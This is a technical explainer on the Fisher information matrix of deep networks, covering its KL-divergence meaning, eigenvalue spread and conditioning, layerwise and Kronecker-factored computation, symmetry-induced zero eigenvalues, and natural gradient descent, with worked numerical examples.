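# The Fisher information matrix of deep networks: computation, natural-gradient training and spectrum

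## What the Fisher information matrix measures in a neural network

The Fisher information matrix of a neural network has one row and one column for each adjustable weight. It measures how much the network's predicted probability distributions change when the weights change slightly. Its main use is in training, where natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of this matrix. The main obstacle is its size. A network with one million weights, small by present standards, has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries.

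The matrix comes from the theory of estimation that the statistician Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s, where it measures how precisely observations can determine an unknown parameter. According to *An elementary introduction to information geometry* (2018), Harold Hotelling in the late 1920s and C. R. Rao in 1945 independently interpreted it as a metric, a rule for measuring distances between probability distributions. This interpretation grew into the field of information geometry, and *Optimal Projection Filters* (2022) counts a 1985 book by Shun'ichi Amari among the field's founding works.

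### A network as a conditional distribution

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Layer l multiplies the previous layer's output vector a_(l-1) by a weight matrix W_l and adds an offset vector b_l, giving s_l = W_l a_(l-1) + b_l. It then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of s_l to get a_l. The first layer receives the input x, and the last produces the network output z, a vector of C numbers. The list of all P parameters, θ, contains every entry of the weight matrices and offset vectors.

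Fisher information is defined for probability distributions, so the network's output z must define a distribution over the possible labels y. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) describe the two standard choices in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*. In regression, z is the mean of a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every coordinate. In classification, the softmax function turns z into C probabilities by exponentiating each entry and dividing by the sum. For example, outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In both cases, the network defines a conditional distribution, p(y | x, θ).

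Training then means making the observed labels probable by minimizing the loss, which is the average of -log p(y | x, θ) over the N training pairs. For Gaussian outputs this is half the squared error plus a constant, and for softmax outputs it is the cross-entropy. Many losses that were not designed as log-probabilities can be treated the same way. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) shows that exp(-loss), after rescaling, defines a suitable distribution over y whenever its integral over y is finite and the same for every z. The gradient is the vector of the loss's P derivatives, one per parameter. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts from θ the gradient times a small number η, the learning rate.

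### The score and the Fisher matrix

For one input and one label, the score is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the parameters:

u(x, y) = ∇ log p(y | x, θ)

It has P entries. A positive entry means that raising that parameter makes the label y more probable. The Fisher matrix is the expected product of the score with itself,

F = E[ u(x, y) u(x, y)ᵀ ],

where x follows the distribution of the inputs and y follows the network's own prediction p(y | x, θ). The entry in row i and column j is therefore the average product of the i-th and j-th entries of the score. To approximate it one could take an input, draw a label at random from the predicted distribution, compute the score, write out the P by P table of products, and average many such tables. The labels in the dataset play no part in this.

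The Fisher information matrix depends on the distribution of the inputs, which is usually unknown. Even when the distribution is known, the average over inputs is too complicated to work out by hand for a multilayer network. Martens notes that Amari worked out this average in 1998 for a network with no hidden layers and Gaussian inputs. In practice, researchers average over the N training inputs instead, which gives the training-set Fisher.

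The score averages to zero over labels drawn from the model. Since p times ∇ log p equals ∇p, this average is the sum of ∇p over all labels, which is the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so its gradient is zero. F is therefore the covariance matrix of the score.

The same trick yields a second formula for F. Differentiating log p twice gives

∇² log p = (∇²p) / p - u uᵀ,

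where ∇² denotes the matrix of second derivatives. Averaging over labels from the model turns the first term into the sum of ∇²p, which is the second derivative of the constant 1 and so vanishes. What remains is F = -E[∇² log p]. *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) goes through this derivation line by line. It requires p to be twice differentiable in the parameters, and for continuous labels it also requires that one may swap the integral and the derivatives.

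Because the loss is -log p, the second formula means that F is the matrix of second derivatives that the loss would have, on average, if the labels were drawn from the network's predictions. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the actual training loss, which uses the observed labels. Martens concludes that each matrix can serve as an approximation of the other "in some sense". This qualification is warranted because the definitions don't guarantee that the two matrices are close if the network's predictions are far from the labels.

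### The link to KL divergence

The most direct interpretation of the matrix comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two, and it is zero only when they coincide. Let δ be a small change to the weights. For a single input, the divergence between the predictions before and after the change is

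KL = E[ log p(y | x, θ) - log p(y | x, θ + δ) ],

with y drawn from the original prediction. Now expand the second logarithm in powers of δ. The constant terms cancel. The linear term is the average score multiplied by δ, and it vanishes because the average score is zero. The quadratic term is -½ δᵀ E[∇² log p] δ, and by the second formula this involves exactly the Fisher matrix. Averaged over inputs,

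KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ,

with an error of third order in δ. *Second-Order Multi-Level Variance Correction for Modality Competition in Multimodal Models* (2026) takes these steps for a general model, and *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) states the result for softmax classifiers, adding that unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate F.

KL divergence is not a true distance, since swapping the two distributions generally changes its value. Close to θ the order does not matter, and Martens gets the same quadratic term by expanding the divergence in the opposite order. Grosse (2021), in *Metrics*, a chapter of course notes on neural network training, argues that the Fisher matrix should be understood primarily as the second derivative of the KL divergence, rather than through the formulas in terms of the score.

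An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, because for any direction v, vᵀFv is the average of (vᵀu)², the squared component of the score along v, and an average of squares cannot be negative. The same result follows from the KL divergence, since a negative eigenvalue would make the divergence negative for some small step, which is impossible. Eigenvalues can be zero, and these belong to directions in which the score has no component for any input or label, so moving along them does not change the predictions to first order.

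### A model with one weight

The smallest useful example is logistic regression with a single weight w. The model predicts the label 1 with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(-wx)) and the label 0 otherwise. The score works out to (y - p)x. Its square, averaged over labels from the model, is x² times the variance of a label that equals 1 with probability p, so the Fisher information at input x is

F = x² p(1 - p).

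The Fisher information is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25 x², and shrinks towards zero as the model approaches certainty. It is 0.09 x² at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 x² at p = 0.99. With x = 1, raising the weight by 0.1 moves a model from p = 0.5 to about 0.525, but from p = 0.99 only to about 0.991. The factor x² appears because the weight affects the prediction only through the product wx, so a larger input magnifies any change to the weight.

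We can also check the KL formula on this example. Starting from w = 0 with x = 1, changing w by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.001249, against a predicted 0.00125. Changing w by 2 gives 0.434, against a predicted 0.5. The Fisher matrix describes the divergence only near the starting weights, so the formula can be rather inaccurate for large steps.

Fisher information does not depend on whether the model's prediction is correct. A model that gives probability 0.99 to the label 1 has Fisher information of about 0.01 x² even if the observed label is 0, although the loss and gradient on that example are large. The value also depends on the choice of parameter. With the probability p as the parameter instead of w, the Fisher information is 1 / (p(1 - p)), which is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. The two results are consistent because, near certainty, a small change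 in w barely moves p, but a small change in p, say from 0.99 to 0.999, makes a large difference to the distribution.

### Eigenvalues as sensitivity, and why their spread slows training

When a network has more than one weight, the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix measure how sensitive its predictions are to weight changes in different directions. The matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to one another, and any weight change is a sum of steps along them. A small step of length ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about ½ λ ε². The weights can therefore move much further along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues than along those with large ones before the predictions change noticeably.

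A two-layer network with one unit per layer and no hidden nonlinearity shows how flat directions arise. The network computes z = w₁w₂x and applies the logistic function to get the probability p, so only the product of the weights affects the prediction. Suppose w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1. Raising w₁ by 3ε while lowering w₂ by ε leaves the product at 3, up to a term in ε², so this direction is flat and has eigenvalue zero. The perpendicular direction, which raises w₁ by ε and w₂ by 3ε, has eigenvalue 10x²p(1 - p).

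A wide spread in the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues slows gradient descent. The simplest example is a linear model with Gaussian outputs, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have root-mean-square sizes of 10 and 1. The Fisher matrix is then the average of x xᵀ, which has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The loss is exactly quadratic and its Hessian is the same matrix, so these eigenvalues are also the curvatures of the loss, and the curvature is 100 times greater along w₁ than along w₂. A choice of units can cause this spread, for example if x₁ is recorded in millimetres when centimetres would have given it the same size as x₂.

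In *A Toy Model*, another chapter of the same notes, Grosse works out what gradient descent does on such a surface. Along each eigenvector, one step multiplies the remaining error by 1 - ηλ, independently of the other directions. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between -1 and 1, so the learning rate must stay below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, here 2/100. Above that limit, the steps overshoot the minimum by more each time. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate for the whole model to a value far too small for the flat direction.

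| Learning rate | Factor per step, curvature 100 | Factor per step, curvature 1 | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | about 229 |
| 2/101 (about 0.0198) | -0.980 | 0.980 | about 115 |
| 0.02 | -1 | 0.98 | never |
| 0.021 | -1.1 | 0.979 | never; the error grows |

The second row uses the best fixed learning rate. *Why Momentum Really Works* shows that this rate is 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest eigenvalues, which makes the error shrink equally fast in the two extreme directions. Each step then multiplies the error in those directions by (κ - 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. This factor is 99/101 for κ = 100. For large κ, a tenfold reduction takes about 1.15 κ steps, so a condition number of 10,000 would need roughly 11,500. Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to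 each update, replaces κ by its square root in the formula. With the best settings, the long-run factor for κ = 100 falls to 9/11, and a tenfold reduction takes between 11 and 12 steps.

When some eigenvalues are zero, Grosse uses the smallest non-zero one to compute the condition number, because on a quadratic loss that is bounded below, gradient descent never moves along the flat directions and they don't slow convergence. Directions with small non-zero eigenvalues converge slowly, which explains why the loss often falls quickly at first, while the steep directions converge, and then decreases slowly for a long time.

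The learning-rate limit of 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue is exact for the linear model but only a local guide for a real network, whose loss is roughly quadratic only near the current weights. The limit also depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Fisher matrix approximates. Where both approximations hold, the remedy is the same as in the example, where dividing each component of the gradient by its own curvature, 100 for w₁ and 1 for w₂, lets a single step with a learning rate of 1 reach the minimum. Natural gradient descent applies this idea to a network, using the Fisher matrix for the curvatures.

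## Computing the Fisher matrix through the layers

The weights affect the prediction only through the C numbers in the network output z. The chain rule therefore splits the Fisher matrix into the derivatives of z, which depend on the network, and a small C by C matrix, which depends only on the predicted distribution. Computing the Fisher matrix this way is faster than averaging score products over sampled labels.

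### The Jacobian and the output Fisher

For one input, the Jacobian J has a row for each output and a column for each parameter, and its entries are the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Let r be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to z, a vector with C entries. By the chain rule, the score is u = Jᵀr. The label affects r but not J, so J stays outside the average over labels:

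E[u uᵀ] = Jᵀ E[r rᵀ] J = Jᵀ F_z J.

The matrix F_z = E[r rᵀ] is the output Fisher, which is what the Fisher matrix would be if z itself were the parameter vector. Averaging over the N training inputs gives the training-set Fisher,

F = (1/N) Σ Jᵀ F_z J,

where J and F_z differ from input to input. Martens credits this formula to a paper by Park and colleagues from 2000. It removes the need to sample labels whenever F_z has a closed form, as it does for both standard kinds of output.

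For Gaussian outputs with variance 1, r = y - z is the noise, whose covariance is the identity matrix, so F_z = I and F is the average of JᵀJ. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) analyses F in an equivalent form, as a sum over outputs of the average outer product of each output's gradient with itself.

For softmax outputs, r is e_y - p, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e_y has a 1 in the position of the label and zeros elsewhere. The average of e_y is p, so F_z is the covariance matrix of e_y:

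F_z = diag(p) - p pᵀ.

The diagonal entries of F_z are p_k(1 - p_k) and the off-diagonal entries are -p_j p_k. For example, outputs of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the rows of F_z are then (0.223, -0.163, -0.060), (-0.163, 0.185, -0.022) and (-0.060, -0.022, 0.082). Every row sums to zero because adding the same constant to all the outputs leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. F_z therefore has rank C - 1.

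The Jacobian form limits the number of non-zero eigenvalues of F. Each input contributes a matrix whose rank is at most that of F_z, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. Hence, as Martens notes, the rank of F is at most N times the rank of F_z. This bound is NC for Gaussian outputs and N(C - 1) for softmax. With 1,000 inputs and 10 classes, a softmax classifier with one million weights has at most 9,000 non-zero eigenvalues and at least 991,000 zero ones. These zeros come from having too few inputs, and adding more can remove them. With a million inputs and 1,000 classes, the bound is 999 million, which does not restrict a network with fewer weights.

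Building J explicitly takes a lot of computation, because each backpropagation yields the gradient of only one number. Ollivier's *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* computes exact Fisher entries for the weights entering each unit by running C backpropagations per input. In a network of n units with at most d incoming connections each, an ordinary gradient takes about nd operations per input, and this method takes about nd² + ndC. That is practical for ten classes, but not for a language model that chooses among 100,000 possible tokens.

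### One block for each pair of layers

Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer, and the Fisher matrix inherits this structure. The forward pass computes the layer inputs a_(l-1) and the pre-activations s_l. The backward pass computes g_l, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to s_l. The softmax belongs to the predicted distribution, so the last layer, L, has no nonlinearity of its own, which means that z = s_L and g_L = r. The signal then moves down through the network by

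g_l = φ'(s_l) ⊙ (W_(l+1)ᵀ g_(l+1)),

where φ' is the derivative of the nonlinearity and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, write the same recursion for the loss instead of the log-probability. This flips the sign of every g_l, but the signs cancel in the Fisher matrix.

The weight in row i and column j of W_l multiplies the j-th entry of a_(l-1) and adds the result to the i-th entry of s_l. The derivative with respect to this weight is therefore the i-th entry of g_l times the j-th entry of a_(l-1), and the derivatives for the whole layer form the matrix g_l a_(l-1)ᵀ. This matrix also includes the derivatives for the offsets b_l if they are treated as an extra column of W_l and a 1 is appended to a_(l-1).

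Stacking the columns of this matrix gives the Kronecker product a_(l-1) ⊗ g_l, which replaces each entry of a_(l-1) by that entry times the whole of g_l. For example, (1, 2) ⊗ (3, 4) is (3, 4, 6, 8). The score of the network is a list of such vectors, one per layer, so its product with itself splits into blocks. The block for layers l and m is

F_(l,m) = E[ (a_(l-1) a_(m-1)ᵀ) ⊗ (g_l g_mᵀ) ],

with the average running over inputs and over labels from the model. Each entry is the average of a product of four numbers, namely the input and the backpropagated signal for one weight and the same two quantities for another. The formula is exact for the given set of inputs. Stacking rows instead of columns swaps the two factors, and Dangel and colleagues warn that this causes bugs, because mathematical papers usually stack columns while software libraries stack rows.

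For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, the block F_(l,l) has a trillion entries. For a single input, the block is a Kronecker product of two matrices with a million entries each, because a_(l-1) is fixed and only g_l varies with the label. The average over inputs generally doesn't factor this way, because a sum of Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product. K-FAC approximates the average with a single Kronecker product.

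The single product is exact in some cases. Dangel and colleagues work out linear regression, where g has identity covariance for every input, so the unnormalized sum over inputs is (Σ x xᵀ) ⊗ I. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) notes that the product is also exact for deep linear networks with Gaussian outputs. The backward recursion in those networks involves only fixed weight matrices, so the covariance of g_l is again the same for every input.

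The blocks that link different layers matter too. Martens and Grosse found in their experiments that the Fisher matrix itself is not even approximately block-tridiagonal, so blocks linking layers that aren't neighbours can also be large.

### Weights shared across positions

A convolution applies one weight matrix at many positions in an image. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, applies its weight matrices at every position in a text. The layer's input then gains an extra dimension of size R, the number of positions, which *Scalable Thermodynamic Second-order Optimization* (2025) identifies with the sequence length for models that map sequences to sequences. The gradient of the shared matrix is the sum of g_(l,r) a_(l-1,r)ᵀ over positions r, and the block becomes

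F_(l,m) = E[ Σ_r Σ_q (a_(l-1,r) a_(m-1,q)ᵀ) ⊗ (g_(l,r) g_(m,q)ᵀ) ].

Each input now contributes R² Kronecker products instead of one.

For example, suppose a network applies a single shared weight w to inputs 1 and 2 at two positions and adds the results, so that z = w + 2w = 3w, with unit Gaussian noise. The four terms of the double sum are 1, 2, 2 and 4, which add up to a Fisher information of 9. If the network instead makes a separate prediction at each position, with independent noise, the information is 1 + 4 = 5. The cross terms vanish because the two scores are independent and each has mean zero.

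Image classifiers that pool all positions into one prediction resemble the first network, and language models that predict a token at every position partly resemble the second. With the input text held fixed, the cross terms between different predictions vanish in a language model. The cross terms between positions generally remain, because attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different positions, lets the use of a weight at one position influence predictions at later ones. The rank bound rises to NR(C - 1) because it depends on the number of predictions rather than the number of texts.

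Reusing weights can also produce very large eigenvalues. Attar, Aboussalah and Hibat-Allah (2026), in *Quantum Geometric Tensor Preconditioning for Stable Training of Recurrent Neural Quantum States*, prove this for a linear recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and multiplies its memory vector by the same matrix at each step. They assume that this matrix is diagonal and that the softmax predictions never become nearly certain in the relevant direction. If a diagonal entry equals 1, the largest eigenvalue grows at least as fast as the cube of the sequence length. This happens because a change to the offset adds the same amount to the memory at every step, so after i steps its effect is i times as large. Squaring these effects and summing over the sequence gives the cube. If a diagonal entry exceeds 1 in absolute value, the growth is exponential.

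### The two-weight network

The earlier network z = w₁w₂x, now with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3, x = 1 and unit Gaussian noise, has Jacobian J = (w₂x, w₁x) = (3, 2). The output Fisher is 1, so F = JᵀJ has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4).

The layer formula gives the same result. The forward pass gives a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 2. In the backward pass, g₂ is the noise y - z, with variance 1, and g₁ = w₂g₂ = 3g₂. The block for the first weight is therefore 1 × 1 × 9 = 9, the block for the second is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, and the block linking the two is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6.

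The eigenvalues are 13 and 0. The eigenvector for 13 is (3, 2), which is the Jacobian, and the eigenvector for 0 is (2, -3). As before, moving along this flat direction changes the product of the weights only at second order. A step of 0.1 times (2, -3) moves the output by 0.06, and the KL divergence is 0.0018, against a predicted zero. A step of 0.1 times (3, 2) moves the output by 1.36, and the divergence is 0.925, against a predicted 0.845.

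Replacing the Gaussian output with a logistic one changes only the output Fisher, which becomes p(1 - p). At z = 6 the predicted probability p is about 0.9975, so p(1 - p) is about 0.0025. This factor multiplies the whole matrix and reduces the large eigenvalue from 13 to about 0.032. The direction (2, -3) still has eigenvalue zero.

More data does not remove this zero eigenvalue, because the Jacobian for any input x is x times (3, 2). Every input therefore adds a multiple of the same matrix, and the rank stays at 1. Without the block that links the layers, the matrix would be diagonal, with entries 9 and 4, and would have no zero eigenvalue.

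### Zero eigenvalues from symmetries

The zero in this example comes from a symmetry. Multiplying w₁ by a number c and dividing w₂ by c doesn't change the network's function, and at c = 1 the weights move in the direction (w₁, -w₂) = (2, -3). The same holds for any network whose weights can move along a smooth path without changing any prediction. Along such a path, log p(y | x, θ) is constant for every x and y, so the score has no component in the path's direction, and that direction has eigenvalue zero for any set of inputs.

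The number of zeros that arise this way depends on the architecture. A ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, allows the same rescaling as the two-weight network. Multiplying all its incoming weights and its offset by a positive c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged, which gives one zero direction per unit. A hidden layer of 1,000 units with a million incoming weights has 1,000 such directions, a small fraction of the total.

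Linear hidden layers are far more redundant, because multiplying the M hidden values by any invertible M by M matrix and undoing this in the next layer leaves the output unchanged. This gives up to M² redundant directions in parameter space. Attar and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their linear recurrent network. With 32 memory units and two possible symbols, that network has 1,186 parameters and up to 1,024 redundant directions. They add that the gated recurrent networks they train do not, in general, have this full symmetry exactly.

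For sigmoid networks, a theorem lists every case in which the matrix is singular, that is, has a zero eigenvalue. Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, considers a network with one hidden layer, Gaussian outputs and an input distribution that is continuous and positive everywhere. Its Fisher matrix is singular if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- A hidden unit has incoming weights that are all zero. Its output is then a constant, which the offset of the output layer could supply instead.
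- A hidden unit has outgoing weights that are all zero, so its incoming weights have no effect.
- Two hidden units have the same incoming weights and offset, or exactly opposite ones. The second case is redundant because the sigmoid satisfies s(-t) = 1 - s(t), so one unit can reproduce the other up to a constant.

It is easy to check that each condition makes the matrix singular. To prove the converse, Fukumizu uses the fact that the matrix is singular only if some nontrivial linear combination of the output's derivatives with respect to the parameters is zero for every input. He then extends the sigmoids to complex inputs, where each becomes infinite at infinitely many points. If none of the three conditions holds, the infinities occur at different points for different hidden units and cannot cancel, so no such combination exists. The full proof appeared in a separate paper in 1996.

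The theorem implies that the Fisher matrix of a sigmoid network with no redundant units is invertible when averaged over the whole input distribution. Swapping two hidden units also preserves the function, but the change is discrete, so it creates no zero direction unless the two units coincide. The Fisher matrix computed on the training set may still be singular because of the rank bound.

Redundant units are still hard to avoid if the network is larger than its task requires. In one of Fukumizu's experiments, a network with three hidden units learned a function that needs only one, so the Fisher matrix was singular at the true solution. He dealt with this by removing redundant units during training. If a network is close to meeting one of the three conditions, its Fisher matrix has a small eigenvalue instead of a zero one, and inverting the matrix produces very large numbers.

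### Multiplying by the matrix without forming it

Many uses of the Fisher matrix require only its product with a vector v. Examples are iterative methods that solve Fx = b for x, and methods that find the largest eigenvalue by repeated multiplication. The Jacobian form gives the product for each input in three passes, working from right to left through JᵀF_z J v:

1. A forward pass computes Jv, the rate at which the outputs change as the weights move along v. If V_l is the part of v that belongs to W_l, and a dot marks a rate of change, the recursion is ṡ_l = V_l a_(l-1) + W_l ȧ_(l-1), followed by ȧ_l = φ'(s_l) ⊙ ṡ_l. It runs alongside the ordinary forward pass.
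2. The output Fisher multiplies the result. For Gaussian outputs nothing changes. For softmax, a vector q becomes p ⊙ (q - pᵀq), where pᵀq is a single number subtracted from every entry. This takes on the order of C operations and never requires the C by C matrix.
3. An ordinary backpropagation starts from this vector instead of the gradient of the loss, and returns Fv.

In the two-weight network with v = (1, 0), the forward pass gives ṡ₁ = 1 and then ṡ₂ = 3. Multiplying by the output Fisher leaves ṡ₂ unchanged, so the backward pass starts from g₂ = 3. It then computes g₁ = 9 and returns (g₁a₀, g₂a₁) = (9, 6), which is the first column of F.

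Martens estimates that multiplying a vector by the Fisher matrix takes about as much computation as standard backpropagation, and Martens and Grosse equate the computation for one product with a curvature matrix to that for one gradient on the same mini-batch. The product requires memory for a few vectors of length P and the stored activations. Software that offers only backpropagation can still compute Jv with two backpropagations, using a trick that Dangel and colleagues describe.

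Multiplying vectors by F takes little compute only when a method needs few products. Recovering all of F this way takes one product per parameter, so a million weights require a million products. Solving for the natural gradient takes far fewer, but Martens and Grosse report that Hessian-free optimization, which uses such products, may need hundreds for a single update.

### The metric on activations

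With the weights held fixed, a Fisher matrix can also measure how much the prediction changes when an activation vector changes. For one input, the Fisher matrix with respect to s_l is G_l = E[g_l g_lᵀ], where the expectation is over labels alone. It has one row per unit instead of one per weight, and it is a factor of the weight matrix's Fisher block, which for a single input is (a_(l-1) a_(l-1)ᵀ) ⊗ G_l. In the two-weight network, G₂ is 1 and G₁ is 9.

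Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, compute this kind of matrix for the residual stream of transformers, the vector that each layer receives, adds to and passes on. At the end of the network, an unembedding matrix turns this vector into one output per token in the vocabulary. The Fisher matrix there is the covariance of the rows of the unembedding matrix, weighted by the predicted probabilities. To reach an earlier layer, they apply the chain rule one layer at a time:

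G_l = Aᵀ G_(l+1) A,

where A is the Jacobian of the map from the vector at layer l to the vector at layer l+1.

This recursion limits how quickly the eigenvalues can spread. For any direction v, vᵀG_l v equals (Av)ᵀ G_(l+1) (Av), and A can stretch v by no more than its largest singular value and no less than its smallest. Dividing the largest possible result by the smallest gives

κ(G_l) ≤ κ(G_(l+1)) κ(A)²,

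where κ(A) is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of A, which must be invertible on the directions considered. A residual layer adds a correction to its input, so A = I + B. If B stretches no vector by more than a factor ρ < 1, each layer multiplies the bound by at most ((1 + ρ)/(1 - ρ))². Over eight layers, this allows growth by a factor of about 25 for ρ = 0.1 and about 43 million for ρ = 0.5.

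The bound allows this growth but does not imply it, and it does not account for cancellations between layers. The number of exact zeros does not grow with depth either, because an invertible A leaves it unchanged. Layer normalization recentres and rescales the activations, and its Jacobian maps two directions to zero, but the residual connection preserves these directions by bypassing the normalization.

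Wang and colleagues measured the matrices in three language models. They computed the full spectrum for GPT-2 Small, which has a 768-dimensional residual stream, but kept only the 50 leading directions for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 dimensions. The condition numbers of the two larger models therefore understate the full spread and are not comparable with those of GPT-2 Small. The effective rank in the table is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to one. It equals the dimension if all the eigenvalues are the same and approaches 1 if one dominates.

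| Model | Layer | Median condition number | Median effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 95 million | 18.2 |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 71 million | 28.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 50 million | 116.5 |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 49 million | 131.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 12,000 | 4.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 4,000 | 5.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 3,900 | 4.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 120,000 | 3.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 18,000 | 4.54 |
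| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 2,900 | 6.07 |

The condition number rises rather slowly towards the input in all three models. In GPT-2 Small it roughly doubles over eight layers, or about 9% per layer. In Qwen3-8B it grows by a factor of 41 over 21 layers, or about 19% per layer. Most of the spread in GPT-2 Small is already present at layer 11, close to the output. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation for the shape of the output matrix, that a prediction usually concentrates on a few plausible tokens.

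They use the matrix for activation steering, which alters a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Among vectors that change a chosen concept score by a fixed amount, to first order, the one with the smallest KL divergence is proportional to G⁻¹q, where q is the gradient of that score. They tested this on three kinds of verb inflection, such as turning "run" into "runs". Replacing G by the identity raised the median divergence on unrelated tokens by a factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small. At the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the factors were 1.79 and 2.45. At the deepest layers they tested in those two models, where the condition numbers are lowest, the difference was not significant.

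## Natural gradient descent and its link to the Gauss-Newton matrix

Natural gradient descent applies the idea behind Wang and colleagues' steering vectors to the weights. It looks for the weight change that lowers the training loss most for a given KL divergence. For the usual losses, it is equivalent to Gauss-Newton, a much older method for least-squares problems. Most practical advice on using the natural gradient comes from treating it as Gauss-Newton.

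### Steepest descent measured by KL divergence

Ordinary gradient descent steps in the direction in which the loss falls fastest for a given step length. It measures that length by the numerical changes in the weights, so the direction depends on the units of the inputs. For example, switching an input from centimetres to millimetres multiplies the effect of one step on the prediction, through that input's weight, by 100.

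Amari (1998), in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, measures the length of a step by how much it changes the predicted distributions instead. Let ℓ be the training loss and ∇ℓ its gradient. A small weight change δ alters the loss by about ∇ℓᵀδ and the predictions by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀFδ. The steepest descent direction is therefore the δ that

minimizes ∇ℓᵀδ subject to ½δᵀFδ = ε,

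for a small fixed budget ε. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, a number μ that acts as the price of the constraint. Setting the derivative of ∇ℓᵀδ + μ(½δᵀFδ - ε) to zero gives ∇ℓ + μFδ = 0, and so

δ = -(1/μ) F⁻¹∇ℓ.

The budget determines μ, which affects only the length of the step. The step always points in the direction of -F⁻¹∇ℓ, the negative natural gradient. Natural gradient descent repeats the update θ ← θ - ηF⁻¹∇ℓ, which divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector of F by the corresponding eigenvalue. Amari, in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, states the result for any matrix that defines a local length, and the identity matrix gives the ordinary gradient.

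One can also penalize the distance moved instead of fixing it. Ollivier writes a gradient step as the minimizer of the loss plus 1/(2η) times the squared distance from the current weights. More generally, Dufort-Labbé, Bacon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* that many optimizers choose the step δ that minimizes ∇ℓᵀδ + ½δᵀBδ and differ only in the matrix B. B is a multiple of the identity for gradient descent, the Hessian for Newton's method, and the Fisher matrix for the natural gradient.

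The formula needs an invertible F, but the Fisher matrix of a network often has zero eigenvalues. The pseudoinverse F† can be used instead, since it inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) shows that -F†∇ℓ is still the steepest descent direction among the weight changes that affect the predictions. If F and the gradient come from the same inputs, the directions with zero eigenvalues can be ignored, because a direction that changes no prediction to first order doesn't change the loss to first order either. Among all the steps with the same effect on the predictions, the pseudoinverse selects the shortest one. That choice depends on the numerical values of the weights, and Martens warns that keeping it independent of the parameterization takes extra care.

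### Invariance to the choice of parameters

KL divergence compares distributions and doesn't depend on how the weights encode them, so the natural gradient should describe the same motion in any set of parameters. To verify this, suppose that θ is a smooth invertible function of new parameters ω, and let A be the matrix of derivatives of θ with respect to ω. By the chain rule, the gradient in the new parameters is Aᵀ∇ℓ and the Fisher matrix is AᵀFA. The natural gradient is then

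(AᵀFA)⁻¹Aᵀ∇ℓ = A⁻¹F⁻¹∇ℓ.

A small change in ω moves θ by A times that change, which cancels A⁻¹ and leaves F⁻¹∇ℓ, the natural gradient in the old parameters. With the ordinary gradient, nothing cancels, and θ moves by AAᵀ∇ℓ instead of ∇ℓ. According to Amari, the Fisher matrix is the only invariant metric on a space of probability distributions, a result proved in information geometry.

The one-weight logistic model shows both behaviours. With x = 1, an observed label of 1 and a starting prediction of p = 0.2, we can train either the weight w or the probability p itself. If we train w, the gradient is -0.8 and the Fisher information is 0.16, so the natural gradient is -5. If we train p, the gradient is -5 and the Fisher information is 6.25, so the natural gradient is -0.8. The two natural gradients agree, because at the starting point p changes at a rate of 0.16 per unit of w, and -5 × 0.16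 = -0.8. The table gives the predicted probability after one step.

| Learning rate | Gradient step in w | Gradient step in p | Natural gradient step in w | Natural gradient step in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.357 | 5.2 (not a probability) | 0.974 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.7 | 0.292 | 0.280 |
| 0.01 | 0.2013 | 0.25 | 0.2081 | 0.2080 |

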